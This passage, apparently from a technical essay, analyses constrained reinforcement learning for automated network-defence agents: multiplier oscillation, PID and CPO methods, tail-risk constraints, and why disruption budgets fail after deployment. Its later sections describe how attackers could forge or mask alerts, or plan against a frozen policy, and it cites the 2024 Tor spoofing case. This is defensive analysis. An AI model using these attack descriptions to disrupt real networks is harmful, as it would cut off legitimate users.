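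The developer should therefore freeze the checkpoint and measure its disruption in fresh episodes. If the policy exceeds the budget, an earlier checkpoint may do better, although in this example the best one within budget is still the policy that ignores weak alerts. The final value of the multiplier does not help the developer choose a policy either. The multiplier averages 5.95 over the cycle, and the best policy at that value also ignores weak alerts.

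Real training is less extreme because PPO changes a policy gradually and can hold it at an intermediate probability of isolating. Oscillation is still common. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw costs oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most of the robot tasks they tried from the same benchmark.

### PID control of the multiplier

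Stooke and colleagues trace the oscillation to the multiplier update. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the running sum of disruption minus the budget. This makes the update an *integral controller*, which reacts late. λ rises for as long as disruption exceeds the budget, so it peaks just as disruption comes back down to the budget. λ is then too high, and the policy cuts disruption well below the budget before λ has had time to fall.

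A version of the alert example with gradual learning shows the effect. Let p be the probability of isolating after a weak alert, so that the value is 500 + 200p and the cost is 10 + 40p. If training moves p along the gradient of the Lagrangian at a rate α, then

p′ = 40α(5 − λ) and λ′ = 40η(p − ¼),

where a prime marks the rate of change during training. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

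p″ = −1600αη(p − ¼).

This is the equation of a frictionless spring, so p oscillates around the optimal ¼ and never settles. Curvature in the reward and the cost can damp the oscillation, but here both are linear in p.

The remedy is to borrow a PID controller from engineering, which adds a *proportional* and a *derivative* term to the integral one:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current cost minus the budget, I is the running sum of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last pass, or zero if the cost fell. Each constant K sets the strength of one term, and with K_P = K_D = 0 the rule is the ordinary update. The proportional term adds friction, −1600αK_P p′, to the spring equation, so the swings die out and p settles at ¼. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is rising towards the budget.

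In the experiments, a faster integral update also reduced the oscillation, but beyond a certain speed it lowered reward because the multiplier swung between extremes. Adding a proportional term kept costs steady and rewards high over a wide range of settings. The derivative term removed the initial overshoot in the task where the researchers demonstrated it.

PID control doesn't guarantee that the final policy is optimal or within budget, and Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis to future work. It also can't remove the jump in the version of the example with exact best responses. The evidence from other researchers is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In one of its driving tasks, both scored 2.91, with average costs of 13.7 and 16.7.

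The scale of the reward also causes trouble, because λ converts cost into units of reward. If the alert example counted damage in units a tenth of the size, the optimal multiplier would be 50 instead of 5. With the same η, the loop would need 24 passes instead of 3 to raise λ above the optimum, and would exceed the budget in all of them. Stooke and colleagues correct this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. In their tests, training then went almost identically whether they divided the rewards by ten or multiplied them by ten.

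### Mixing policies, or smoothing the best response

Another fix is to deploy all the policies from training as a mixture, from which the agent picks one at random for each episode. Liu (2023), in *Primal-Dual Algorithms for Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, sets out a proof by Vaswani and colleagues that such a mixture comes within any chosen error ε of both the optimal value and the budget. The proof requires the exact best policy at every pass and a ceiling U on the multiplier, above its optimal value λ\*. The number of passes is

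T = (4U² / (ε²(1 − γ)²)) × (1 + 1/(U − λ\*)²).

With γ = 0.99, λ\* = 5, U = 10 and an error of one unit on totals that can reach 100, this comes to about 4.2 million passes in the worst case. In the alert example, a mixture of the last four policies is already exact. But that mixture far exceeds 20 units in about a quarter of its episodes, as the once-per-episode mixture in the previous section does.

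For a small model, a designer can avoid this by averaging the policies' occupancy measures and recovering one policy from the average. In the alert example, that gives the optimal policy. Averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not have the same effect, because a network's output is not linear in its parameters.

*Regularised* methods change the problem so that the current policy itself converges. Researchers call this *last-iterate convergence*, and it justifies deploying the last checkpoint. A common way to get it is to add a small bonus for randomness, which makes the best policy change smoothly with the price. Suppose the agent receives τ times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of its choice after each alert. The best probability of isolating after a weak alert is then

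p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 5)/τ)),

which falls gradually from near 1 to near 0 as the price passes 5. With τ = 1 and the same η = 0.07, the multiplier goes 0, 2.08, 4.04, 5.36, 5.81, 5.97 and settles at 6.10. At that price p is ¼, the cost is 20 and the value is 550, so the last policy is the optimal one to within rounding.

Too large a bonus distorts the result. With τ = 20, the loop would settle on a policy that uses 20 units but isolates on only 80% of strong alerts, and the value would fall to 461. A weak bonus keeps the distortion small but brings back the sharp jump, so η must shrink along with τ. Proofs of last-iterate convergence also generally require accurate gradients, and a neural network trained on noisy batches does not provide them.

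### Constrained Policy Optimization

The best-known alternative is CPO, from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which is designed to keep every policy during training near the limit, not just the final one. At each update, CPO solves a small constrained problem: it maximises the estimated gain in reward while keeping the estimated cost within the budget and the new policy close to the old one. It computes a new multiplier as part of each solution instead of carrying one over from the previous update.

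In the alert example, CPO with exact estimates would start from a policy that isolates only on strong alerts and raise p a little at each update. It would stop at p = ¼, the highest value the budget allows.

With real estimates, Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)²,

where δ limits the distance between the old and new policies and ε_c is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound is very loose at realistic discounts. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_c = 0.1, it permits an excess of 140 units, although the discounted total cannot exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1.

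In the original experiments, simulated robots had to run in circles without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept costs close to the limit, while a multiplier method with the same kind of policy update often exceeded the limit or overcorrected. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the policy within the limit but could greatly reduce reward. Fixed penalties did even worse. In one task, a penalty of 1 led to enormous costs, and a penalty of 5 led to policies that never earned any reward.

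The later benchmark contradicted this ranking. Ray and colleagues, who included CPO's lead author, found that CPO exceeded the cost limit in nearly all of their 18 tasks. Its average excess was 59% of ordinary PPO's, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 2.6%, but CPO earned about three times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian. They attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and think their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They used three random seeds per task, tuned the methods by hand and left out a learned failure predictor from the original CPO, so the comparison doesn't settle the ranking. Researchers still build on CPO, for example in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

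The main argument for CPO is safety during training. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) point out in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* that the Lagrangian method is safe once it converges but often breaks the limit before then. These violations matter for a robot that learns in a real building, but a response agent trains in a simulator, where a needless reinstallation harms nobody, so its designer can care mainly about the final policy.

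### The duality gap with neural policies

Searching for the best multiplier makes sense only if the constrained problem has no duality gap, or a small one. For finite models, the absence of a gap follows from the linear program. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) extends this result to continuous states and actions, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and the Slater condition holds. The proof also uses occupancy measures. A weighted average of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy, so the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget, which is enough to rule out a gap.

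The theorem assumes that the agent can use any policy at all, while a neural network can represent only some of them. Suppose that for every possible policy, the network can match its action probabilities to within a total error of ε in each state. Paternain and colleagues show that the optimal value of the dual problem is then below the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + λB) ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost per step and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With B₀ = B = 1, λ = 5, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 6 points on a scale that runs to 100. The researchers add that many networks in use don't meet the condition, because they output only the mean and variance of an action. This objection applies to motor commands more than to a response agent, which assigns a probability to each action on a finite list. A response agent has a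 different problem, because the theorem assumes that it observes the full state.

The convergence result assumes that step 3 always comes within some δ of the best policy for the current multiplier, and the final error includes this training error δ. In a small navigation task where the best policy could be computed exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single gradient step per pass, which is closer to normal practice, the gap shrank more slowly and approached only a neighbourhood of zero. Even the exact result concerns the value of the dual problem, so it does not rule out the cycle in the alert example.

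### Language models

The same loop can train response agents built on language models, which are increasingly common. In Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people compare pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One network learns to predict the helpfulness judgements and supplies the reward, and another learns to predict the harmlessness judgements and supplies the cost. PPO then trains the language model on reward minus λ times cost, while λ is adjusted according to the average predicted cost. Safe RLHF-V (2025) applied the approach to models that also process images. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative to PPO's clipping, and adopting it would change only step 3 of the loop. A response agent has one advantage over a chatbot, because its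 cost can be a count of reinstallations instead of a network's prediction. In both cases, the limit applies to an average over the training data.

### What remains after training

When training ends, the developer saves the network that turns observations into action probabilities. The measured costs, the budget d and the rule that updates λ remain in the training software. In the standard method, the network does not receive λ as an input, so λ affects the deployed policy only through the weights learned in training. Those weights do not change if the agent later incurs higher costs than it did in training.

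## A budget met on average and a budget met in every episode

A policy can meet the average budget of a standard CMDP exactly and still exceed it in a large share of its episodes. Kushwaha and colleagues write that the constrained formulation treats costs as hard constraints. This is true of the expected cost, since no amount of extra reward can justify raising it above the budget. But a security manager who sets a hard limit of 20 isolations means that no episode may have 21. The standard CMDP does not guarantee this, even if the solver finds the exact optimum and the network never changes.

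### The violation rate in the alert example

Under the optimal policy, the chance of an isolation at each step is 0.02 + 0.08 × ¼ = 0.04. The disruption cost C of an episode over 500 steps is therefore binomial, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4. About 44% of episodes have more than 20 isolations, and about 11% have 26 or more.

A designer can lower the violation rate by training against an average below the real budget. A violation rate of 5% requires the mean to fall to about 14, so the agent isolates after one weak alert in ten instead of one in four. The value falls from 550 to 520, because the agent gives up six isolations worth only 5 points each. For a violation rate of 0.1%, the mean would have to fall below 10, and the agent would start to ignore strong alerts at a loss of 50 points each. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual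 Methods* (2019) uses a margin of this kind. It replaces a limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour with a limit on average cumulative cost, and then tightens the new limit.

Policies with the same mean can have different violation rates. The once-per-episode mixture described earlier has the same mean and value as the optimal policy, but it goes over budget in only about 25% of episodes, usually by about 30 isolations.

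### What an average guarantees

For a cost that is never negative, Markov's inequality limits how often an episode can reach a given total k:

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k

If the mean is 20 isolations per episode, at most half of episodes can reach 40, but up to 95% (20/21) could reach 21. The mean alone guarantees nothing stronger. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a policy with a budget of 25 that uses 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean is 10, yet one episode in ten uses four times the budget, the largest share that Markov's inequality allows.

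A designer who relied on the inequality for a 5% violation rate would have to hold the mean to 0.05 × 20 = 1 isolation per episode. The value in the alert example would then be 50, compared with 520 for the margin calculated from the actual distribution. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cumulative cost can imply a limit on probability but is not equivalent to one.

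The loss can be smaller. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, simulated a battery in a small power grid and allowed a 15% chance of excessive line overload. The best policy under the Markov version of the limit earned 0.2% less than the true optimum. However, the Markov version needed far more data. It could not certify any policy with 10,000 samples per state-action pair, while their direct method found the optimum in all 60 trials with 5,000.

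### Chance constraints

A *chance constraint* limits the violation rate directly:

P(C > d) ≤ δ

Here δ is the share of over-budget episodes that the organisation will tolerate. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, adapt Lagrangian training to this limit. After each batch of episodes, the multiplier changes according to the share that went over budget:

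λ ← max(0, λ + η(share over budget − δ))

The policy update then subtracts λ once from the result of each over-budget episode, so λ penalizes the violation rather than each isolation. The proof guarantees convergence only to a locally optimal policy.

Whether an episode goes over budget depends on its whole course, so the violation probability is not linear in the ordinary occupancy measure. Lu and Yi point out that the set of acceptable policies is then generally not convex. Adding the running total to the state restores linearity, because we can count one when the total passes d and zero at every other step, and the expected count equals the violation probability. In the alert example, this multiplies the number of states by 22.

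When δ is small, both training and testing require many episodes. If one episode in a thousand goes over budget, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no violation. The multiplier falls after each of those batches, and the policy update gets no information about which actions lead to violations. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sampled episodes for a problem of at most 20 steps.

To test the finished policy, Lu and Yi run it in fresh episodes and accept it only if the measured violation rate is at least ρ/2 below δ. The test requires 2 ln(2m/ζ) / ρ² episodes, where m is the number of budgets and ζ is the allowed probability of a wrong verdict. With one budget, ζ = 5% and ρ = 2 percentage points, that is 18,445 episodes. Halving ρ quadruples the number.

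A chance constraint also doesn't account for the size of a violation. An episode with 21 isolations counts the same as one with 210, so the constraint gives an agent no incentive to limit further isolations once it has passed the limit. In one of Chow and colleagues' experiments, a simulated buyer had to accept a fluctuating price within 20 steps, and at most 5% of runs could cost 3 or more. The chance constraint lowered the 95th-percentile cost from 3.22 to 2.30, but the average cost of the worst 5% of runs rose from 3.33 to 4.01.

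### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes. With α as the share of episodes that count as the worst, the constraint is

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[(C − ν)+] / α } ≤ d,

where (C − ν)+ is the excess of C over ν, or zero if there is none. The best ν is the cost that separates the worst α of episodes from the rest. Some papers, including Chow and colleagues', use α for the confidence level instead, so their 0.95 corresponds to 0.05 here.

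If CVaR is within the budget, at most a share α of episodes can exceed the budget. In the alert example, the worst tenth of episodes under the optimal policy average 28 isolations. Under the once-per-episode mixture, which exceeds the budget in fewer episodes, they average more than 56.

Lagrangian training now adjusts three things at different speeds. The threshold ν changes fastest and rises whenever cost exceeds it in more than a share α of episodes. The policy changes more slowly, with a penalty of λ/α for each unit of cost above ν. The multiplier λ changes slowest and rises while the estimated CVaR exceeds d. In the buyer experiment, this method reduced the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes from 3.33 to 2.21, while the mean cost rose from 1.11 to 1.34.

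The estimate is noisy because it uses only the worst episodes. With α = 0.1, a test of 100 episodes uses only the worst ten. One method that Tetteh and Fleming tried updates the multiplier from the last ten training episodes, so at the same α the estimate is the cost of a single episode. Another trains a network to predict the distribution of future cost for each state and action. This makes better use of the data but adds prediction error.

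Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, on simulated robots that had to avoid hazards within a budget of 25. The worst tenth of episodes used 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, and so failed the standard criterion too. The clearest case of an average hiding bad episodes is CPO on one task, where the mean was 19 but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

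Tighter constraints did not help in the two hazard tasks where the researchers tried them. In 38 training runs, rewards collapsed before the tail came within budget. In tasks where robots had to run within a speed limit, several methods succeeded, and training against a lower average was enough in single-seed tests. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A response agent may be closer to the running robots, because each unit of disruption comes from an action it chose rather than an accidental collision. Measured violation rates for network defenders are a better guide than this analogy.

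The constraint must apply to the CVaR of *cost*. Many risk-averse methods instead guard against the episodes with the lowest *reward*, as Chow and colleagues do in an advertising experiment with a guaranteed minimum number of clicks. For a response agent, the lowest rewards usually come from the most damaging intrusions, which the agent avoids by isolating more machines. In the alert example, a policy that optimized only its worst rewards would isolate on every alert and average 50 isolations.

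### Almost-sure constraints

The strictest criterion is the episode budget itself. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as an *almost-sure* constraint:

P(C ≤ d) = 1

Requiring the budget to be met in every episode is a chance constraint with an allowed violation probability of δ = 0, and it works poorly with Lagrangian training. No policy can have a violation probability below zero, so the Slater condition fails and no longer bounds the multiplier λ. The update can also never lower λ, because the share of episodes that violate the budget never falls below δ.

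Instead of using a Lagrange multiplier, *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the policy its remaining budget as an input and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is used up. An infinite penalty would enforce the constraint exactly, but training requires a finite one. In the paper's tests, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations, but some returned at values of 10,000 and above, apparently for numerical reasons.

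Their method kept every test episode within budget in a simple pendulum task but left a few violations in harder robot tasks. Even 100 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of 3%. In a double-pendulum task, CPO and a Lagrangian method met the budget on average by favoring safety from some starting positions and performance from others. Violations under these two methods therefore depended partly on the starting position, so whoever controls that position can change how often they happen.

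Proving that an event never happens also takes strong assumptions. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes work on learning the smallest budget that an agent can meet with certainty. The guarantees assume that every possible event has at least some minimum probability, because otherwise no amount of data can rule out an event that has not yet occurred.

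In the alert example, the agent can satisfy the constraint by counting its isolations and stopping at 20. The table compares policies that isolate after every strong alert and a fixed share of weak ones. If the agent isolates after a quarter of weak alerts, the value falls to about 502, because the budget sometimes runs out before a strong alert arrives. Isolating after only a tenth of weak alerts leaves more of the budget for strong ones.

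| Requirement | Share of weak alerts | Mean isolations | Violation rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at most 20 | 25% | 20 | 44% | 550 |
| Violation rate of at most 5% | 10% | 14 | 5% | 520 |
| Worst tenth averages at most 20 | 8% | 13 | 3% | 517 |
| Violation rate of at most 1% | 5% | 12 | 1% | 510 |
| Never above 20 (stops at 20) | 10% | 14 | 0% | 516 |

### Discounted budgets undercount late disruption

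The standard CMDP definition discounts costs as well as rewards. With γ = 0.99, an isolation that costs one unit at step 300 counts as only 0.05 units, although the organisation experiences the full outage.

In the alert example, isolating on every alert causes 50 isolations per episode but a discounted cost of only 9.9, so a limit of 20 on the discounted cost would have no effect. Suppose the designer lowers the limit to 3.97, the discounted cost of 20 isolations spread evenly over the episode. If the reward is not discounted, the best policy ignores weak alerts for the first 136 steps and then isolates on all of them. It meets the discounted limit with about 39 isolations per episode, nearly twice the real budget.

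Chow and colleagues leave the cost in their chance constraint undiscounted because future threats often matter as much as present ones. Sootla and colleagues also use undiscounted costs, as Silva does for network defence. Tetteh and Fleming describe a common compromise, which is to train the cost-predicting network on discounted totals but evaluate the finished policy on undiscounted ones. The policy then gives too little weight to disruption that its actions cause much later.

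### Every criterion assumes the training environment

Lu and Yi define the violation probability for a particular policy, transition function and distribution of starting states. CVaR depends on the same three things, and an almost-sure constraint covers only the episodes that they make possible. Since the attacker's tactics are part of the transition function, a different attacker can change the violation rate of a fixed policy. Testing the policy in 18,445 fresh episodes does not remove this dependence, because those episodes come from the same simulator and attacker.

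## Why the trained budget holds only in the training environment

The expected disruption cost of a response agent depends on both its policy π and the transition function P of the network where it runs, so it is more exactly written as V_c(π, P). Training searches for a policy with V_c(π, P₀) ≤ d, where P₀ is the transition function of the simulator, including its simulated attacker. If an attacker changes tactics after the policy is frozen, P changes while π stays fixed, and the inequality the developer checked no longer applies to the network the agent is defending.

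This holds however π is found, even by the exact linear program. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) warns that a deployed policy may easily violate constraints it satisfied in training. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose ageing equipment no longer moves as the simulator predicted.

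### The optimal policy has no margin

A policy whose expected cost is well below its budget can absorb some change in P, but the optimal policy usually can't. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best policy within the budget, so every tempting policy exceeds the budget. Their Lemma 2 states that if a tempting policy exists, the optimal policy's expected cost equals the budget.

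The proof uses a once-per-episode mixture like the one described earlier. In the alert example, isolating only on strong alerts leaves half of the budget unspent. Switching to isolating on every alert in a quarter of episodes uses up the budget and raises the value from 500 to 550, so isolating only on strong alerts is not optimal. The same construction improves any policy that leaves part of the budget unspent. The agent must be able to toss a coin at the start of each episode and remember the result, but Liu and colleagues add that in most environments ordinary policies can also reach the limit.

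In the alert example, the optimal policy therefore uses the whole average budget. If the average number of strong alerts rises from 10 to 11 per episode, the policy isolates 21 times on average and exceeds that budget. If it rises to 15, the policy isolates 25 times on average, and the violation rate rises from 44% to about 82%.

A trained network is only roughly optimal, so the checkpoint may happen to cause less disruption than the budget allows. But Lagrangian training works against any such margin, because whenever the policy's disruption is below d, the multiplier falls and the next update penalizes disruption less.

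### How far the cost can move

A standard bound limits the change in cost when the environment changes a little. Let ε be the largest *total variation* distance between P₀ and P for any state and action, meaning the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. Suppose each step costs between 0 and C. Write V₀(s) and V(s) for the policy's expected discounted cost from state s in the old and new environments, and D for the largest difference between them. The immediate costs cancel, which leaves

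V(s) − V₀(s) = γ Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_{s′} [ P(s′ | s, a)(V(s′) − V₀(s′)) + (P(s′ | s, a) − P₀(s′ | s, a)) V₀(s′) ].

The first term in the brackets contributes at most D. The second contributes at most εC/(1 − γ), because no more than a share ε of the probability moves and V₀ lies between 0 and C/(1 − γ). Hence D ≤ γD + γεC/(1 − γ), and so

D ≤ γεC / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows the cost to change by up to 99 units, while the largest possible total is 100. For any policy whose cost is already above 1 unit, the bound doesn't exclude any possible increase.

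This result is the *simulation lemma* of reinforcement learning, and it is looser than it needs to be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the two environments drift apart by another 1% at every step, even after they have nothing left in common. They track the overlap between the two distributions of states instead, which is still at least (1 − ε)^t after t steps. When only the transitions change, this gives

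D ≤ C/(1 − γ) − C/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or 49.7 units for the same numbers. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound is possible, using an example with two states. A version for a response agent would be a network that stays quiet in training, so that the agent never isolates anything. After deployment, an intruder has a 1% chance per step of gaining a permanent foothold, and from then on provokes an isolation at every step. Without discounting, the same reasoning allows an average of about 401 isolations in a 500-step episode.

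In the alert example, a 1% chance per step of a forged strong alert adds five isolations per episode, or about one unit of discounted cost. This increase is much smaller than the bound because an alert at one step has no effect on later ones, whereas the bound allows for changes that persist, as a real foothold does.

A designer can also use the bound to choose a margin. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) average the mismatch over the states the policy visits in simulation and add a term for different starting states. The margin left after deployment is at least the margin in simulation minus the resulting bound. If γ = 0.99, training to a limit 10 units below the real one covers an average mismatch of only about 0.001.

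An attacker can easily exceed that limit. The standard attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 degrades services with probability 0.25 when it controls a machine in a subnet it has not yet scanned. An attacker that always degraded services in that situation would shift up to 75% of the probability.

### Forged alerts and masked intrusions

We can assess the risk more directly by calculating what particular attacks would do. The table shows the results of several attacks on the frozen policy from the alert example, which isolates after every strong alert and a quarter of weak ones. The last column gives the best value an agent could achieve while averaging no more than 20 isolations, if it knew the new alert statistics but had no other way to tell real alerts from false ones.

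| What the attacker does | Mean isolations | Value | Best value within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as in training | 20 | 550 | 550 |
| Forges 30 strong alerts per episode | 50 | 550 | 250 |
| Makes its strong alerts look weak | 12.5 | 175 | 280 |
| Does both of these | 42.5 | 175 | 280 |
| Makes weak alerts look strong | 50 | 700 | 280 |
| Attacks twice as often | 40 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

To forge an alert, the attacker only has to set off the detector, for example by running a conspicuous scan from a machine it is willing to lose. The policy isolates after each of the 30 forged strong alerts, as well as after the usual 10 strong and 10 weak ones. The forged alerts alone exceed the budget of 20, so every episode violates it. The value stays at 550 because the agent handles the real alerts as before, so an operator who monitored only the damage prevented would not notice the violations.

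Masking has the opposite effect. If all 10 strong alerts look weak, the agent sees 50 weak alerts and isolates after a quarter of them, or 12.5, only 2.5 of which are disguised strong alerts. The value falls to 2.5 × 50 + 10 × 5 = 175, less than a third of what it was. The violation rate also falls, from 44% to below 2%, so the agent keeps to its disruption budget more reliably than it did in training while missing three quarters of the most serious intrusions. An intruder who wants to steal data quietly therefore has good reason to prefer masking.

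Making weak alerts look strong is what Liu and colleagues call a *maximum reward* attack, which alters the agent's observations to raise its reward. Any attack that pushes the reward above the constrained optimum makes the agent behave like a tempting policy, and every tempting policy exceeds the budget. Here, the agent isolates on all 50 alerts and prevents 700 units of damage instead of 550. Liu and colleagues argue that such an attack is stealthy because a sharp drop in reward might warn the operator, while a rise would not. It would suit an attacker who wants to interrupt the business.

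Retraining would bring the policy back within its budget in each of these cases, but it would not restore the defence, because the attacker has made the alerts less informative. With 30 forgeries among 40 strong alerts, each isolation on a strong alert prevents only 12.5 units of damage on average, and no policy that relies on the same alerts can prevent more than 250 units with 20 isolations.

### Faster and unfamiliar intrusions

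An attacker can make the policy exceed its disruption budget without deceiving anyone. If real attacks become twice as frequent, the frozen policy isolates 40 times. These isolations are all of the kind the policy learned to make in training, and they prevent 100 more units of damage than the best policy within the budget would. Managers might well accept more disruption during a wave of attacks, but the policy would exceed the limit without their approval.

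Speed matters separately from frequency. Isolation prevents only the damage that has not yet happened, so if an intruder does half of the damage before the agent reacts, the value of isolation falls to 275 while the cost stays at 20. A fast intruder can also lead the agent from machine to machine. In CAGE Challenge 4, a Restore takes five steps. If the intruder moved on each time, one agent could spend the whole episode reinstalling 100 machines that the intruder had already left, twice what Silva's downtime budget allows for all five agents together.

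New kinds of intrusion may lead to states that never occurred in training. The linear program does not restrict the action in a state that the policy never visits. A neural network will produce action probabilities for such a state, but these are extrapolated, and training never counted the disruption they cause against the budget.

The defender is also likely to learn about new techniques late. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) adds new attacker actions to the second CAGE challenge and adapts existing defenders to them. This first required training attackers that used the new actions well, because without such attackers the defenders had nothing to adapt to.

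### An attacker who plans against the policy

A frozen policy is part of the attacker's environment, so choosing the best attack is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the attacker is the agent and its reward is the disruption or damage it causes. An attacker who has a copy of the policy, or can probe it often enough, can solve this problem with standard reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues analyze an attacker who can alter only what the agent observes. At each step, the attacker picks a false observation from a permitted set, the policy acts on it, and the real network changes in response to that action. When the policy is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Such a process always has an optimal policy with one definite action per state, so the strongest attack needs no randomness. The next section covers experiments on simulated robots that measure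 how much damage these attacks do.

Liu and colleagues also bound the damage in terms of how smoothly the policy responds to small changes in its input. Suppose that no permitted change to an observation shifts the agent's action probabilities by more than one percentage point. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, their bound still allows an excess of up to 992 units, nearly ten times the largest possible total. Smoothness is also a doubtful assumption for a policy whose main inputs are yes-or-no flags, because raising one flag can change the agent's action from waiting to reinstalling a machine.

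### What the defender can assume about the shift

How well a defender can prepare depends on where the shift comes from. Some differences between training and deployment are *random*, meaning nobody chose them. For example, the simulator may have the wrong alert rates. The real environment is then unknown, but it stays the same and does not react to the policy, so measurements taken there remain valid.

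Tangri and Calliess use this property in Dejavu, a method that tests a new policy before deployment. Dejavu runs a policy already known to be safe in the real environment and records its actions and costs. It then estimates the new policy's cost without running it, by reweighting the recorded costs according to how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the same actions. The new policy replaces the old one only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the limit. A poor simulator makes the test slower to pass but does not weaken the guarantee. In three simulated benchmarks with 20 training runs each, Dejavu kept the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy within the permitted 10%. But Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that the guarantee assumes independent episodes and fixed dynamics in the real environment.

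A *fixed new attacker* uses tactics that were absent from training but does not change them in response to the defender. Data collected before it arrives are of little use, and its tactics may differ greatly from anything in the simulator. But once it is active, the defender can measure the policy's cost against it and retrain, so the main risk is in the first episodes.

Researchers often test this case by training a defender against one of the two scripted attackers in the second CAGE challenge and evaluating it against the other. B-line heads straight for the most important server, while Meander explores the network on the way. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025), a defender trained only against Meander scored −15.9 against B-line. One trained only against B-line scored −20.8 against Meander, and its results varied much more. These scores combine losses from the attack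 with a one-point penalty for each Restore, so they don't show how often the defender reinstalled a machine or whether it would have stayed within a budget.

An *adaptive attacker* can invalidate the measurements by behaving like the training attacker while the security team tests the policy, then changing tactics once the policy is in use. Dejavu would approve the policy using data that accurately describes the test environment but not the one the policy will face in use. In *Trident* (2026), attack programs generated by language models worsened the returns of four CAGE Challenge 4 defenders by 628% on average, relative to the default scripted attacker. Against an adaptive attacker, the defender can rely only on limits to what the attacker can do, such as how many alerts it can forge in an hour, and has to plan for the worst behaviour within those limits.

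### Documented abuse of automatic responses

Learned response agents are not in use on real networks, so the known cases involve fixed rules. As early as February 2000, Andy (2000) warned in *Automated IDS response*, a post to a firewall mailing list, that if a company's intrusion detection system blocks suspicious addresses automatically, a hacker could fake the addresses of its customers or partners to try to get them cut off.

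An attacker used much the same trick against the Tor anonymity network in October 2024. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the Tor Project's account, reports that the attacker sent connection requests with Tor relays' addresses forged as the source. The relays therefore appeared to be scanning other people's machines, which triggered automated abuse complaints to the companies that hosted them. *censorship attack against the tor network* (Osservatorio Nessuno, 2024), written by an organisation that runs relays, adds that the attacker aimed the traffic at decoy machines and at networks whose detection systems send such complaints.

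A few relays went offline temporarily, and Tor's users noticed nothing. The Tor Project and its partners traced the source and got it shut down on 7 November, although some relay operators reported more spoofed traffic afterwards. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reports that many of the complaints came from a single service, which then began working on a way to recognise faked addresses. The case shows that forging evidence can be effective and take few resources. But the victims did not own the detectors, and a hosting company had to act on a complaint before a relay was disconnected. An agent that isolates machines on its own network would not have that intermediate step.

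Account lockout is another automatic response that an attacker can set off at will, since anyone who knows a username can enter wrong passwords until the system locks the account. In 2017, IBM X-Force investigated a wave of incidents in which the QakBot banking malware locked hundreds to thousands of users out of their computers and their companies' servers in rapid succession. iTnews' *Resurfaced Qakbot malware causes Active Directory lockouts* attributes this to brute-force password guessing, so the lockouts were probably a side effect and not the aim. Even so, a rule that makes sense for a single account shut out much of the workforce when the malware triggered it on many accounts at once.

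### When a frozen policy stays within budget anyway

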